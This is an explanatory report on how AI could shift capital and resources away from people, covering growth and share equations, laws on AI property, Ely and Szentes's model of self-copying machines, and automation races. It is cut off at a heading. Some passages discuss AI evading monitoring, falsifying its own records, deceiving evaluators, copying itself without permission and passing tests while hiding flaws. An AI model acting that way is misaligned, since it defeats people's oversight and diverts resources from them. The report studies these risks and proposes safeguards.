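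Growth models treat machines as objects with a cost, an output and a lifespan. Machines in these models have no goals of their own, so the households that own them receive the income they generate. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, for example, the share of income that workers lose goes to shareholders, pension savers and other owners of capital. A falling labour share therefore means that people receive a smaller share of income from work and a larger share from ownership, while AI receives none.

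This is an assumption of the models, so they provide no evidence on whether AI systems will acquire property.

### How one holder's share grows

Suppose one holder has capital K₁ and everyone else has K₂. The holder could be an AI system, a company or a foreign country. Let g₁ and g₂ be their net accumulation rates, meaning how fast their holdings grow each year after depreciation, taxes and spending. If x is the holder's share of all capital, the odds x/(1 − x) equal K₁/K₂. A ratio grows at the difference between the growth rates of its two parts, so the odds grow at g₁ − g₂, and

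dx/dt = (g₁ − g₂)·x(1 − x)

If the gap is constant, this is the logistic equation from the first section, which has no threshold. Going from 1 per cent to half raises the odds from 1/99 to 1, which takes a time of ln 99 (about 4.6) divided by the gap.

For example, suppose all capital earns 10 per cent a year after depreciation, people spend half of what they earn, and an AI holder reinvests everything. The AI holder's capital then grows 5 percentage points faster than people's, and its share takes about 92 years to rise from 1 per cent to half. After forty years it is only 7 per cent. If capital earns 50 per cent, roughly what Binder's estimates imply for a fully automated economy, the same habits produce a gap of 25 points and the rise takes about 18 years. In both cases, people's own capital has grown to 99 times its initial size by the time their share falls to half.

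Any positive gap, if it lasts, eventually gives the faster accumulator nearly everything, and closing the gap at any point stops the drift.

The equation also can't explain how AI systems would get their first capital, since a share of zero stays at zero. In a May 2024 essay, the blogger Beren expects capital to pass gradually from human owners to AI systems, because investors cannot predict exactly what a new kind of business will earn. They therefore cannot charge the systems the full value of the capital they use, and the systems keep the difference. Even if only 1 per cent passes to the systems in each round of growth, Beren argues, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically towards zero.

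If leakage ran at 1 per cent a year and nothing came back, people's share would halve in 69 years. Leakage starts the shift, but where it ends depends on how much capital flows back to people. If people recover 3 per cent of AI-held capital each year through taxes, and both sides otherwise accumulate at the same rate, the AI share settles at 25 per cent. If AI holders instead accumulate 5 points faster before these transfers, it settles at about 56 per cent.

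### What would add a threshold

The share equation gains a state threshold if the gap changes sign as the share rises. Suppose an AI holder's capital grows 3 points slower than other people's when its share is tiny, keeps pace at 30 per cent, and grows 7 points faster when it owns nearly everything. Then

dx/dt = 0.1·x(1 − x)(x − 0.3)

which is the toy equation from the first section, running ten times more slowly, so the threshold is a share of 30 per cent.

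Increasing returns to scale could produce such a pattern. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that much of the limit on firm size comes from people, who can pass on only so much of what they know and may shirk when nobody is watching. AI agents can share information almost instantly, and a firm could copy an improvement in one agent to all the others. The agents' work also generates data that improves later work, so costs may keep falling as the firm grows.

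In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms active in many industries. This is a parameter threshold because the change comes from the cost of organising, not from any firm's starting size. The model describes how many firms there are, not who owns them, and people could own all of them.

The share equation can have a state threshold only if a holder's size relative to others matters. If the advantage instead comes from being able to afford one chip plant, a small holder whose capital is growing at all will eventually be able to afford one too.

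Political influence could depend more directly on relative wealth. Suppose AI-held capital would grow 5 percentage points a year faster than other capital, but an annual tax of 7 per cent on it makes it grow 2 points slower. If AI holders could get the tax repealed once they owned a fifth of all capital, one-fifth would be a state threshold. Whether wealth brings influence in this way is an empirical question.

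### A foreign owner who buys the capital stock

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) shows how much can change hands without any AI system owning anything. The simulation follows 2,000 households, a firm, a government and the rest of the world for 600 periods, and records every payment by one party as a receipt by another. Robots take over routine work and AI cognitive work. A foreign company owns the AI models and charges the host country, which Wossnig likens to Britain, a licence fee of about 13 per cent of output.

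The foreign owner uses the fee to buy shares in the country's capital, and ends up with about 70 per cent of it. Taxes slow the purchases if they reach the fee:

| Policy | Foreign share of capital at the end |
|---|---|
| No tax on the fee or on robots | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 51% |
| 30% tax on the fee, paid out to residents | 40% |

The robot tax does little because competition keeps profits on robots low, while the fee comes from control of the AI models. If the fee grows as automation deepens, the foreign share reaches 82 to 99 per cent.

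The licence fee drives the result. In an earlier version without one, foreigners start with 60 per cent of the capital, and residents buy them out until foreigners own less than 5 per cent. If the AI company is domestic, foreign ownership doesn't rise. The problem is then inequality at home, and a wealth tax can reach the owners because they live in the country.

The figure of 70 per cent also depends on closing the economy to trade in goods. A foreign company paid in pounds would normally spend some of them on British exports, or sell them to someone who wanted to. In the simulation it can only buy British assets, so it saves the whole fee. Wossnig then lets the company take part of the fee as goods. As that part rises from nothing to the whole fee, the foreign share falls from 70 per cent to zero. The country keeps its capital but has less of it, because exported goods cannot become new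 machines at home. Output ends up at roughly 70 per cent of its level in the closed version. Wossnig considers it realistic for the company to take about half the fee as goods, based on how foreign investors use their profits.

The fee is an assumption about a mature market. Wossnig notes that the leading AI companies were still losing money, and competition between them could shrink the fee.

The result doesn't automatically carry over to the world as a whole, even though the world has no outside trading partners. Human owners of AI companies can spend money on houses and holidays instead of more capital. An AI system that held property and wanted nothing for itself except more capital would save by choice what Wossnig's foreign owner has to save because of the accounting.

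### Machines as economic actors

The economist Anton Korinek studies an economy with such holders by treating people and machines symmetrically. Both use up resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and both supply work. Economists class a person's food as consumption and a machine's electricity as a cost or an investment, a distinction that reflects whose interests they assume the economy serves.

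Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, works through an example with one input that nobody can make more of, such as land:

Y = T^ω · (a·L + b·Λ)^(1−ω)

T is land, ω is its share of income, L is the number of people and Λ is the number of machines. Each person does *a* units of work and each machine does *b* units. The number of people or machines grows if each gets more than its upkeep and shrinks if each gets less.

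Because everyone shares the same land, an extra unit of work adds less output than the average unit. When land earns 20 per cent of income, machines must do at least 25 per cent more work than people per unit of upkeep for the economy to support more people. Below that level, machines compete with people for resources.

Ownership of the land then decides who benefits. Suppose output is 100, of which land earns 20, people's work earns 5 and machines' work earns 75, and the machines need all 75 for upkeep. If people own the land, they receive 25. Korinek observes that this outcome could mean either that people own everything, including the machines, or that the machines are free but "broke". The flow of resources is the same in both cases. If machines owned the land instead, people would receive only 5, and their numbers would fall if they needed 10 to live.

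Korinek proves that if machines keep getting more productive, the human population shrinks towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- AI systems have no property rights, so people keep everything beyond the machines' upkeep.
- AI systems have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into the goods people need.
- Human labour is essential for something that AI systems cannot do without.

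The result assumes that population depends on resources per person, an idea Korinek takes from the eighteenth-century economist Thomas Malthus. Birth rates in rich countries stopped following that pattern long ago, so the model is a poor guide to population size while people are well off. It is more relevant if other buyers bid up the price of land or energy until people can no longer afford necessities.

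In a later talk, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) lists ways for machines to gain a larger share. Within the market, they can start with more, be more productive (higher returns in the share equation) or be more patient (higher saving). Outside it, they can outwit people or use force. The computer virus Clark described uses capital it does not own, because it runs on other people's processors. Korinek's suggested policies include guaranteeing a subsistence income and reserving some property rights for people.

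Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, looks for early signs in the US national accounts, counting investment as resources that machines absorb. In 2018, investment was 18 per cent of output and household consumption was 68 per cent. But investment includes houses, and most investors in 2018 expected to spend the proceeds one day. The investment share would measure what machines absorb only if people could no longer turn capital back into consumption.

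Korinek also sees large companies as forerunners of AI actors, because they accumulate wealth while their shareholders have limited control. He considers Google and Facebook the clearest examples, according to Darden Ideas to Action's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*. The comparison is weaker where a founder keeps firm control of the company, a possibility the 2019 talk also describes.

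People could lose the protection in Korinek's third condition without anyone planning it. Suppose entrepreneurs set up companies without human staff in finance and logistics because such companies are efficient and easy to audit. Others do the same in mining, oil and forestry, until the companies can supply each other with everything they need. The companies would then not need to buy anything from people, and no single developer would have been responsible for making the whole system safe. The system's waste and resource use could harm people even without any intent to harm them. But people who still owned the companies would have leverage besides trade, so a great deal depends on who owns them and what ownership allows the owners to do.

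### What the law allows

Hadfield and Koh explain that people and companies need a registered legal identity to use the courts, and that AI agents have no equivalent. They consider two solutions. The first is to register every agent to a person or company that is liable for whatever it does. This fits badly with existing law, which rarely holds people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent. The second is to make the agent a legal person, as the law did with corporations. A court could then order the agent to pay damages, but only if it had assets to seize. AI systems might therefore acquire property so that people they harm can collect damages, rather than because anyone thinks the systems deserve it.

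Several US states have moved to rule this out. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a 2026 survey of these laws, counts twelve states with bills and four that have passed them: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Utah's law is being challenged in court and objects that none of the laws has an expiry date or provides for scientific review.

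Ohio's bill, still pending in June 2026, would ban AI systems from owning property or leading a business (Strohacker 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). *Ohio House Bill 469* quotes a clause that assigns any assets linked to an AI system to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". Those could be three different people, so the bill would keep ownership with humans but would not always determine which person owns the assets.

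Delaware may go the other way. More than two-thirds of the 500 largest US companies were incorporated there in 2022. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a review by the law firm Fasken, describes a draft law for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" that would have an AI agent as its manager and need no directors or employees. The company could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Its one member, either a person or another company, would supply the capital and be broadly like a shareholder. Legislators could take up the draft when they return in January 2027. The law would begin as a supervised trial and lapse after three years unless they extended it.

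The company would hold title, not the AI system. If the company's member can withdraw the profits or replace the manager, people own the assets and AI operates them. But if the member is another company that nobody watches, no person actively controls the assets. If, in addition, only the AI manager can decide what to do with the profits, AI owns the assets for the purposes of this report.

Critics have focused on liability. According to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, the member would have to pay the company's debts only if the member left the company short of capital or used it for fraud or other lawbreaking. Law professor Christopher Bruner told WHYY that Delaware had no overall plan for dealing with harm such companies might cause. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, replied to similar criticism that the aim is to define where liability falls, not to remove it.

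Capital requirements may be easy to get around. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper by Claudio Zucca, who argues that AI entities cost so little to create that owners can spread their activities across many. For example, an owner with $1 million in one company can lose all of it in a single accident, but if the money is split equally among a hundred companies, an accident at one of them costs the owner $10,000. If many of the entities run on the same AI model, one defect could cause accidents at all of them at once. AI systems with this kind of personhood might own very little, while the people behind them kept most of the wealth.

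Elsewhere, Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed "non-human corporations".

Legal scholars disagree about whether letting AI systems own property would make people safer. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, in the *Virginia Law Review*, treats basic private-law rights for AI as a precondition for regulating it further. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, warn that almost any such right would be a step towards disempowering people, and want the law to require a human in control of every AI system. The share equation is a reason for caution about rights to accumulate. The law could let AI systems hold enough money to pay damages but limit how much they reinvest, and a cap on holdings would keep the AI share from compounding.

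### Whether title keeps people in control

People may lose control even if they keep legal title to everything. Beren compares them to Europe's landed aristocracy, which owned most capital and dominated politics when the Industrial Revolution began. It lost its leading position within one or two centuries, in some countries without violence, as factories and railways replaced land as the most valuable kind of capital. Landowners could have bought into the new industries, but the fastest-growing firms were new, hard for outsiders to judge and often able to expand from their own profits. Someone who bought a share of every established company would have missed most of the growth.

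Aristocrats lost ground to industrialists, who could own property. If AI systems cannot own property, the gains from new industries go to the people who own the new companies. The history is therefore good evidence that today's owners may lose out to tomorrow's, but weaker evidence that people as a whole would lose out to machines. That would require AI systems to have legal rights or to gain control without them.

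Beren argues that people might lose practical control of capital long before their ownership share falls. Shareholders already know much less than managers about the companies they own, and someone with a small stake in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any of them. AI managers would be faster and better informed, and could coordinate with each other more easily.

Shareholders don't have to understand a business to take money out of it. A pension fund that could enforce a dividend of 4 per cent a year could pay its pensioners even if nobody at the fund knew what the machines were making, but it would have little say over whether they built hospitals or more data centres. Shareholders can receive income without having control, and the right to income is easier to keep because a court can check whether a company has paid. That right still depends on courts and governments that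 people control.

Beren accepts that people could become far richer while their share of the economy shrinks, and that their political power might outlast their economic power, with welfare states passing on some of the surplus. Beren also sees little direct commercial reason to build AI systems with independent long-term aims, since customers want systems that follow instructions. Such systems would be more likely to come from mistakes, hostile people, or firms that grant a little more autonomy each year to save money. Beren proposes preventing AI populations that can trade, copy themselves and cover their own costs, which would require every country to cooperate. Rules that ensure a person can inspect and overrule each system would help, but a firm that follows them may work more slowly than one that doesn't.

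## How markets select machines that build more machines

People could lose the benefit of their machines just because markets favoured machines that build more machines, even if no AI system owned property or had aims of its own. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how this could happen in an economy of ordinary profit-seeking firms. An earlier essay, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), concentrates on the advantages AI systems might have over people. In Ely and Szentes's model, machines compete with each other rather than with people, who lose out as a side effect.

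### An economy of machines and electricity

The economy has three goods: hardware, electricity and a consumption good. Each firm runs one machine, which is a unit of hardware with software on it. The firm chooses how much electricity to give the machine, and the software determines what the machine makes. A machine with software of type m first builds m new machines, then turns any remaining output into consumption goods. It installs an exact copy of its own software on every machine it builds.

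Machines last one period, so each must build one replacement to keep the total constant. The supply of electricity is fixed, so each machine gets less as the number of machines grows. People own the firms and the electricity, and they can unplug any machine, but they cannot rewrite the software.

As an illustration, suppose N machines together produce

2.25N/(1 + N/2000)

units of output. With 1,000 machines, each produces 1.5 units. If each builds one replacement and makes 0.5 units of consumption goods, people get 500 units in total, the most this economy can sustain. With 2,500 machines, each produces exactly one unit, just enough to replace itself, and people get nothing.

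If firms could choose how to divide their output, competition would lead to the 500 units. A new machine would sell for the same price as a unit of consumption goods, and each firm would pay 0.5 for electricity, so it would break even. People would spend their income from electricity on the consumption goods. This illustrates the first welfare theorem, which holds that competitive markets waste nothing under certain conditions. Ely and Szentes ask whether the theorem still holds when software makes the choice.

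The analysis requires an economy to be evolutionarily stable, a concept from biology. This means that a few machines with different software, perhaps caused by a copying error, cannot outgrow the usual ones and will either die out or remain a negligible share. Solow's steady state is stable in a different sense, which is that the capital stock returns to its old level after a disturbance. An economy could be stable in Solow's sense and still fill up with a different kind of machine.

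Suppose a variant makes 1.1 copies and 0.4 goods, while the ordinary machine makes 1 copy and 0.5 goods. If prices do not react and both get the same electricity, the ratio of variants to ordinary machines rises by 10 per cent each generation, compounding as in the share equation. Starting from one machine in a thousand, the variants equal the ordinary machines in number after ln 999/ln 1.1, or about 73 generations. They are easy to overlook for most of that time, because even after 49 generations they are only about a tenth of all machines, and the average machine makes only 2 per cent fewer goods than before.

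### When buyers can read the software

With full transparency, each type of software has its own market price. Ely and Szentes prove that some set of prices then keeps the efficient economy stable.

Whether the variant spreads depends on prices. If all machines sold for one unit, a firm with the variant would earn 1.1 from copies and 0.4 from goods, for a total of 1.5. An ordinary machine earns the same, so the firm would give the variant just as much electricity and it would spread. But if machines that make more than one copy were worth nothing, the firm would have only 0.4 units of goods to sell against an electricity bill of 0.5, and would do best to unplug the variant.

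Both sets of prices are consistent with competitive equilibrium. The theorem shows that transparency makes a stable, efficient economy possible, but not that a market would settle on the prices that protect it.

### When nobody can tell machines apart

If buyers know nothing about the software, all machines sell at one price and receive the same electricity. The efficient economy is still an equilibrium, but any variant that makes more than one copy will spread through it.

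A variant that makes only 10 per cent more copies can eventually leave people with no consumption goods. Once all 1,000 machines are of this type, they make 400 units of goods in the first generation, but their number grows by 10 per cent each generation. Each machine therefore gets less electricity, and because the software prioritises copying, the whole shortfall comes out of consumption goods. In the illustration, goods run out after eight generations.

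People could hold the number of machines at 1,000 by scrapping one new machine in eleven, which would preserve the 400 units. Ely and Szentes note that free scrapping would leave their analysis qualitatively the same. One reason is that random scrapping removes the same share of every type, so a variant making 1.2 copies would still outgrow one making 1.1.

The only stable outcome is an economy with 2,500 machines that make only their own replacements. Machines and electricity both have a price of zero, because neither produces anything people can use. No variant can spread further, since each machine has only enough electricity to make one copy. Hadfield and Koh call the result a stark failure of the first welfare theorem.

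This outcome may be less secure than the theorem suggests. Because electricity would be free, anyone could give a machine extra power to see what it would make. A surviving machine with the original software would then make one copy and turn the rest of its output into goods. The stability test leaves out such experiments because newcomers in the test get the same electricity as other machines.

### When monitoring is good but imperfect

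In the third case, which Ely and Szentes consider the most realistic, buyers see a reading of how many copies a machine's builder made. The reading equals the true number plus a random error of at most ε. An ordinary builder makes one copy, so a reading above 1 + ε proves that the builder was a variant.

The harshest response is to destroy every machine whose builder had an impossible reading. Even then, a variant that makes m copies multiplies each generation by

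m·G(1 + ε − m)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is at most x. The first factor is the reproductive advantage and the second is the chance of escaping detection. If the product is above one, the variant spreads.

For example, let ε be 0.1, and let the probability density of errors fall in a straight line from its peak at zero to nothing at ±0.1.

| Extra copies made by the variant | Chance of an impossible reading | Growth factor per generation |
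|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.001 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 2% | 2% | just under 1 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.55 |

Monitoring stops a variant that makes 1.1 copies from spreading, but not one that makes 1.01. Halving the number of extra copies halves the reproductive advantage but cuts the risk of detection to a quarter, so a small enough deviation always gives a net advantage. More accurate monitoring narrows the range of variants that can spread but never eliminates it. Ely and Szentes therefore conclude that the only stable economy is the one without consumption, however accurate the monitoring.

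The proof depends on the distribution of monitoring errors. At m = 1, the growth factor rises with m at the rate 1 − g(ε), where g is the density of errors. The theorem assumes that g has no jumps, so g falls to zero at the limit ε and the growth factor must rise above one. If errors were equally likely anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, a variant with 1 per cent extra copies would have a 5 per cent chance of detection and would die out. Real measurement errors usually do become rarer towards the extremes, so the assumption is reasonable, but "however precise" does not cover every kind of monitoring. Errors that follow a bell curve have no upper limit, so an ordinary machine could produce any reading, and prices then impose no penalty on variants.

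The theorem also compares two resting points but does not describe how an economy moves from one to the other. It shows that variants can enter the efficient economy but not the economy without goods.

### Which assumptions carry the result

**Exact copying** is one of the model's strongest assumptions. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) studies AI systems that design their successors, which may differ greatly from their parents, while people decide how much computing power each system's descendants get. A family's long-run success depends on the geometric mean of its growth factors. If these alternate between 1.5 and 0.6, the family shrinks by about 5 per cent a generation, even though their ordinary average is 1.05.

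Harris proves that reproductive success need not rise over time in such a population, and may even fall to zero. Selection reliably favours the fastest growth only under further assumptions. In the main theorem, Harris assumes that growth factors have an upper limit and that every system has at least a fixed chance, η, which can be small, of producing a copy that goes on copying itself exactly for ever.

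People could deliberately interrupt exact copying by installing trusted software on a tenth of all new machines, chosen at random. A variant that made 1.1 copies of itself would then pass its software to only 0.99 of them on average, so it would decline even if nobody had identified any machine running it. Ordinary machines would lose nothing. With the monitoring in the table, reinstalling software on one machine in 200 would be enough to stop every variant. In the model, this policy restores the efficient outcome, but it requires a master copy that people can trust and machines that cannot undo the installation.

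**Inspecting lineages** would also help. In the model, a price reflects one reading about a machine's immediate builder, so buyers never pool the evidence on related machines. Given the reading errors in the illustration, about 150 readings would be enough to identify, with reasonable confidence (three standard errors), a family that makes 1 per cent too many copies. A deviation of 0.1 per cent would take about 15,000. Families provide more readings as they grow, so in a large economy buyers could detect a variant while it was still rare.

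That requires reliable records of which machine built which. Hadfield and Koh warn that, without robust record-keeping, AI agents might be able to erase or falsify their records. They cite a model in which cooperation among long-lived participants always breaks down if they can manipulate their own records.

A regulator could scrap every new machine with a reading above a cutoff that 2 per cent of ordinary machines exceed. Ordinary machines would have to make about 1.02 copies each to compensate, leaving people with 4 per cent fewer goods. But a variant making 1 per cent more copies than that would lose 4.6 per cent of them to the cutoff and fall behind by about 1.6 per cent each generation. Variants making fewer extra copies would fall behind too. Private buyers have no reason to follow this rule, because they know that a machine with a high but possible reading is almost certainly as good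 as any other. For the rule to work, the regulator has to commit itself to scrapping good machines.

Another option is to limit copying directly. *Robot Evolution*, a paper on the ethics of evolving robots, proposes central reproduction centres that count new robots, cap the number made per day and test each one before release. If a centre allowed every machine exactly one replacement, software that called for more would have no advantage. The limit would fail if machines could build others outside the centres, including in countries that had not agreed to it.

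**Unlimited time** matters because evolutionary stability does not depend on speed. With the monitoring in the table, the fastest-spreading variant needs about 1,400 generations to go from one in a thousand to equal numbers. If the readings were ten times as accurate, it would need about 138,000. At one generation a year, both spans are far longer than a human lifetime. Better monitoring therefore has great practical value, because it can delay the theorem's long-run outcome until it no longer matters, even though it does not change that outcome.

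The delay could be much shorter if software could take over existing machines instead of needing new ones. At one generation a week, 73 generations take less than a year and a half. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers.

Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a post about the first draft, suggests modelling machines that multiply at the expense of other machines. It also proposes richer contracts between people and machines, which could work if machines responded to rewards, but in this model their software is fixed. Finally, the post suggests letting costs rise as machines multiply. Higher costs would slow variants down but need not stop them on their own. A variant that made 1.1 copies and only 0.2 goods would still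 spread if buyers couldn't tell it from other machines, because its growth depends only on the copies it makes.

### Can people breed machines safely?

In an abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Müller and colleagues distinguish two ways AI might evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, as farmers do with livestock. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from the environment. *The Selfish Machine* argues that far-sighted people could select for traits such as obedience, so even a ruthless market would not necessarily favour selfish machines.

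Ely and Szentes's economy is closer to the first scenario, since people buy every machine and control its electricity. Selection still goes wrong because buyers can't tell the machines on offer apart, so foresight helps them little. This is a counterexample to any claim that controlling purchases is enough for people to keep control, but it doesn't rule out that they could do so with better information or rules about copying.

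Müller and colleagues give another reason breeding might fail. People evaluate complex AI systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want human control over AI reproduction to be central and "absolute and complete".

Deception would make selection harder still. In Ely and Szentes's model, monitoring errors are random, and software cannot influence them. If a variant could make 1.1 copies while producing a reading of 1, it would escape every price penalty and grow by 10 per cent a generation. Harris considers AI systems that gain resources both by being capable and by deceiving the people who judge them. Under the assumptions of the main theorem, if the contributions of capability and deception add up and evolve independently, selection raises both to the highest levels it can reach.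 Harris therefore suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement.

People can at least count the copies a machine builds. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds before they can control replication or selection. For physical machines, one candidate would be the number of new machines built for each one that wears out, compared with the number people ordered. A discrepancy in the total would show that something was wrong, but not which machines were responsible. Random reinstallation would not require people to identify those machines.

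### Output lost to unchecked AI

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a different way for AI to divert resources from people without hostile intent. Firms use AI for work that would cost too much to check. Some of it meets every measurable target without doing what people wanted, such as code that passes its tests but contains a security flaw. With Λ now standing for the amount of AI work, measured in units of output, the diverted resources are

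X = (1 − τ)·u·Λ

Here u is the share of AI work that people can't verify, and τ measures how closely the AI's behaviour matches human intentions, from 0 to 1. The loss reduces what is left for new capital:

dK/dt = Y − C − X − δK

where C is human consumption.

Suppose capital is worth three years of output, δ is 5 per cent and people consume 75 per cent of output. Without diversion, 10 per cent of output is left each year to add to the capital stock. If AI does work worth half of output, half of that work is unchecked and τ is 0.8, diversion takes 5 per cent of output and halves the amount added. If nobody checks the work and τ falls to 0.6, diversion takes 20 per cent of output and the capital stock shrinks.

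Imperfect checking helps more directly here than in Ely and Szentes's model. Halving the unchecked share halves the loss, because X depends on how much unverified work AI does now, not on which software has left the most descendants. A small loss stays small unless u, τ or Λ changes.

Catalini and colleagues expect all three to worsen if nobody intervenes. AI's abilities grow faster than people's capacity to check them, and τ falls as the gap widens. Automating junior jobs also leaves fewer future experts to do the checking. Firms may use AI to check AI, but a checker built like the system it checks is likely to miss the same mistakes. Investment in training and verification could keep the loss within bounds.

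The two models also differ in where the resources go. In Ely and Szentes's model, they become machines, so the economy in the illustration has 2,500 machines when 1,000 would be best. In Catalini and colleagues' equation, diverted output adds to neither consumption nor capital, so the economy can run short of working equipment while measured output booms.

Whether the diverted resources are a loss depends partly on whose welfare counts. Catalini and colleagues give AI's use of resources a weight between zero and one in their measure of welfare. That use is pure waste if the weight is zero, but counts as consumption by humanity's successors if the weight is one. In the second case, a fall in human consumption could be acceptable if AI systems gained enough. Ely and Szentes count only what people consume, so by their measure an economy of 2,500 machines that produces nothing for people has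 no value.

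## Why actors automate when all might prefer restraint

Firms and governments may see losses like these coming and automate anyway. This is a dilemma only if they would all be better off if they all held back. In Ray and Mookherjee's model, wages can rise without limit while labour's share of income falls towards zero. Workers who care only about what they can buy would have no reason to prevent this, though they might object if a smaller share also meant less political influence. If owners gain from automation and workers lose, their interests conflict, and firms have no reason to agree on restraint.

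### The same choice in different games

Suppose two actors, such as firms or countries, each choose whether to automate or hold back. The table shows one actor's payoffs in three invented cases. The other's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| Game | Both restrain | Restrains alone | Automates alone | Both automate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dilemma | 4 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
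| Assurance game | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

With the top row's payoffs, both automate and both are glad of it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each actor does better by automating, whether the other holds back (5 instead of 4) or automates too (2 instead of 0). Both therefore automate and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. Promises don't help unless something enforces them, because an actor that believes the other's promise still does best by breaking its own.

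The assurance game differs from the prisoner's dilemma in a single number. Automating alone now pays 3 instead of 5, so an actor that expects restraint prefers to restrain too. Joint restraint is an equilibrium, meaning that neither actor gains by changing its choice alone, but so is joint automation. If p is the chance that the other actor restrains, restraint is the better choice when

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p)

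which means p must exceed two thirds. Two governments that each put the chance at 60 per cent will both automate, even though both would rather not.

General accounts of AI races often blur the difference between an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, write that coordination failures prevent collective action "even when everyone agrees on the problem". If each side trusted the other to act on that agreement, it could be enough in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

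### How a cascade starts

Suppose there are a hundred firms, and each firm's payoff is the average of what it would get from playing against each of the others. With the assurance payoffs, a firm restrains if more than two thirds of the others do. If all the firms are alike, this is a state threshold. If only a few firms automate, the rest still restrain, but once more than about a third have automated, the rest automate too.

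Real firms differ in how much they gain by moving first. If automating alone pays t and the other payoffs stay the same, a firm restrains only when the share of others restraining is above 2/(6 − t). Suppose t is 5 for ten firms, 3.8 for 22 and 3 for the other 68, and all 100 start out restraining.

Ten of the 100 actors automate regardless of what the others do. Another 22 will restrain only if at least 91 per cent of the others do, but each now sees only 89 of the other 99 restraining, or 90 per cent, so they automate as well. The remaining 68 need two thirds of the others to restrain. Each sees 67 of 99 still restraining, which is just enough, so the cascade stops.

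If t had been 3.8 instead of 3 for just two of those 68 firms, 24 firms would have automated in the second wave. Each of the remaining 66 would then have seen 65 of the other 99 firms restraining, slightly less than two thirds, so every firm would have automated.

A prisoner's dilemma can produce the same rush to automate without a cascade, because each firm automates whatever the others do. Persuading the first ten firms to wait would prevent the cascade in the example, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would affect only those ten.

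### Firms that share their customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competing firms face a prisoner's dilemma because workers are also customers. In its model, N identical firms in one sector split total sales equally. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the cost savings, but the worker then spends less, and all N firms share the lost sales.

Let w be the wage for a task, c the cost of having AI do it, and ℓ the sales that the sector loses when a firm automates it. ℓ equals the wage, multiplied by the fraction of it that workers spend in the sector and by the fraction of lost income that they fail to replace. If switching to AI has no adjustment costs, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma when

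ℓ/N < w − c < ℓ

The left-hand inequality means that a firm saves more than it loses in its own sales. The right-hand one means that the firms together lose more than they save.

For example, suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $60 with AI, workers spend 80 per cent of their wages in the sector, and those who lose their jobs find no other income. Automating one task saves $40 and destroys $80 of sales. With ten firms, the one that automates loses only $8 of those sales, so it gains $32, while the other nine lose $72 between them. If each firm has one such task, its profit changes as follows:

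| What happens | Change in the firm's profit |
|---|---|
| No firm automates | $0 |
| It automates alone | +$32 |
| All ten automate | −$40 |
| It alone holds back | −$72 |

Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that firms could understand all this perfectly and still not stop.

The dilemma depends on how much of their lost income displaced workers recover. If they recovered more than half in this example, ℓ would drop below $40 and all the firms would profit from automating together. Workers would still be poorer, but the firms would have no reason to want restraint. If workers moved to better-paid jobs, ℓ would be negative and firms would automate too little, because each would get only a tenth of the extra sales it created. Falk and Tsoukalas note that workers displaced in past waves usually suffered large, lasting losses of earnings.

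When each further task is harder to automate, firms stop partway. Each automates a fraction (w − c − ℓ/N)/a of its tasks, where a measures how steeply adjustment costs rise, but their joint profits are highest at (w − c − ℓ)/a. If displaced workers replace three quarters of their income, so that ℓ is $20, and a is $100, the ten firms automate 38 per cent of their tasks, although 20 per cent would earn them the most. Firms can therefore automate too much even where some automation benefits them all. A monopolist would choose 20 per cent because it would bear the whole loss of sales itself, so the excess is greatest in sectors with many small competitors.

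Although the paper describes an arms race, its basic model has no cascade in which one firm's automation pushes others to automate. Rivals' automation reduces a firm's sales by the same amount whatever the firm does, so its incentive to automate doesn't change. If wages fall as workers lose their jobs, automation by some firms even makes automating less attractive to the rest. In an extension where AI produces more per task than people, firms do automate to win market share from each other, but their gains cancel out once they have all automated.

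The claim that everybody loses also leaves out customers whose income comes from outside the sector. In the basic model, AI does the same work as the people it replaces, so the sector produces as much as before and prices fall until everything sells. These customers get the same goods for less. The paper's measure of the loss counts workers' income and owners' profits but not this gain, so the result shows that the sector's workers and owners are worse off, but not that society as a whole is.

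The March 2026 version concludes that only a tax on automation can fully correct the problem. A differently worded abstract, quoted in Unpopular Front's *marx keynes and ai*, omits the word "only".

### Whether other spending replaces the workers'

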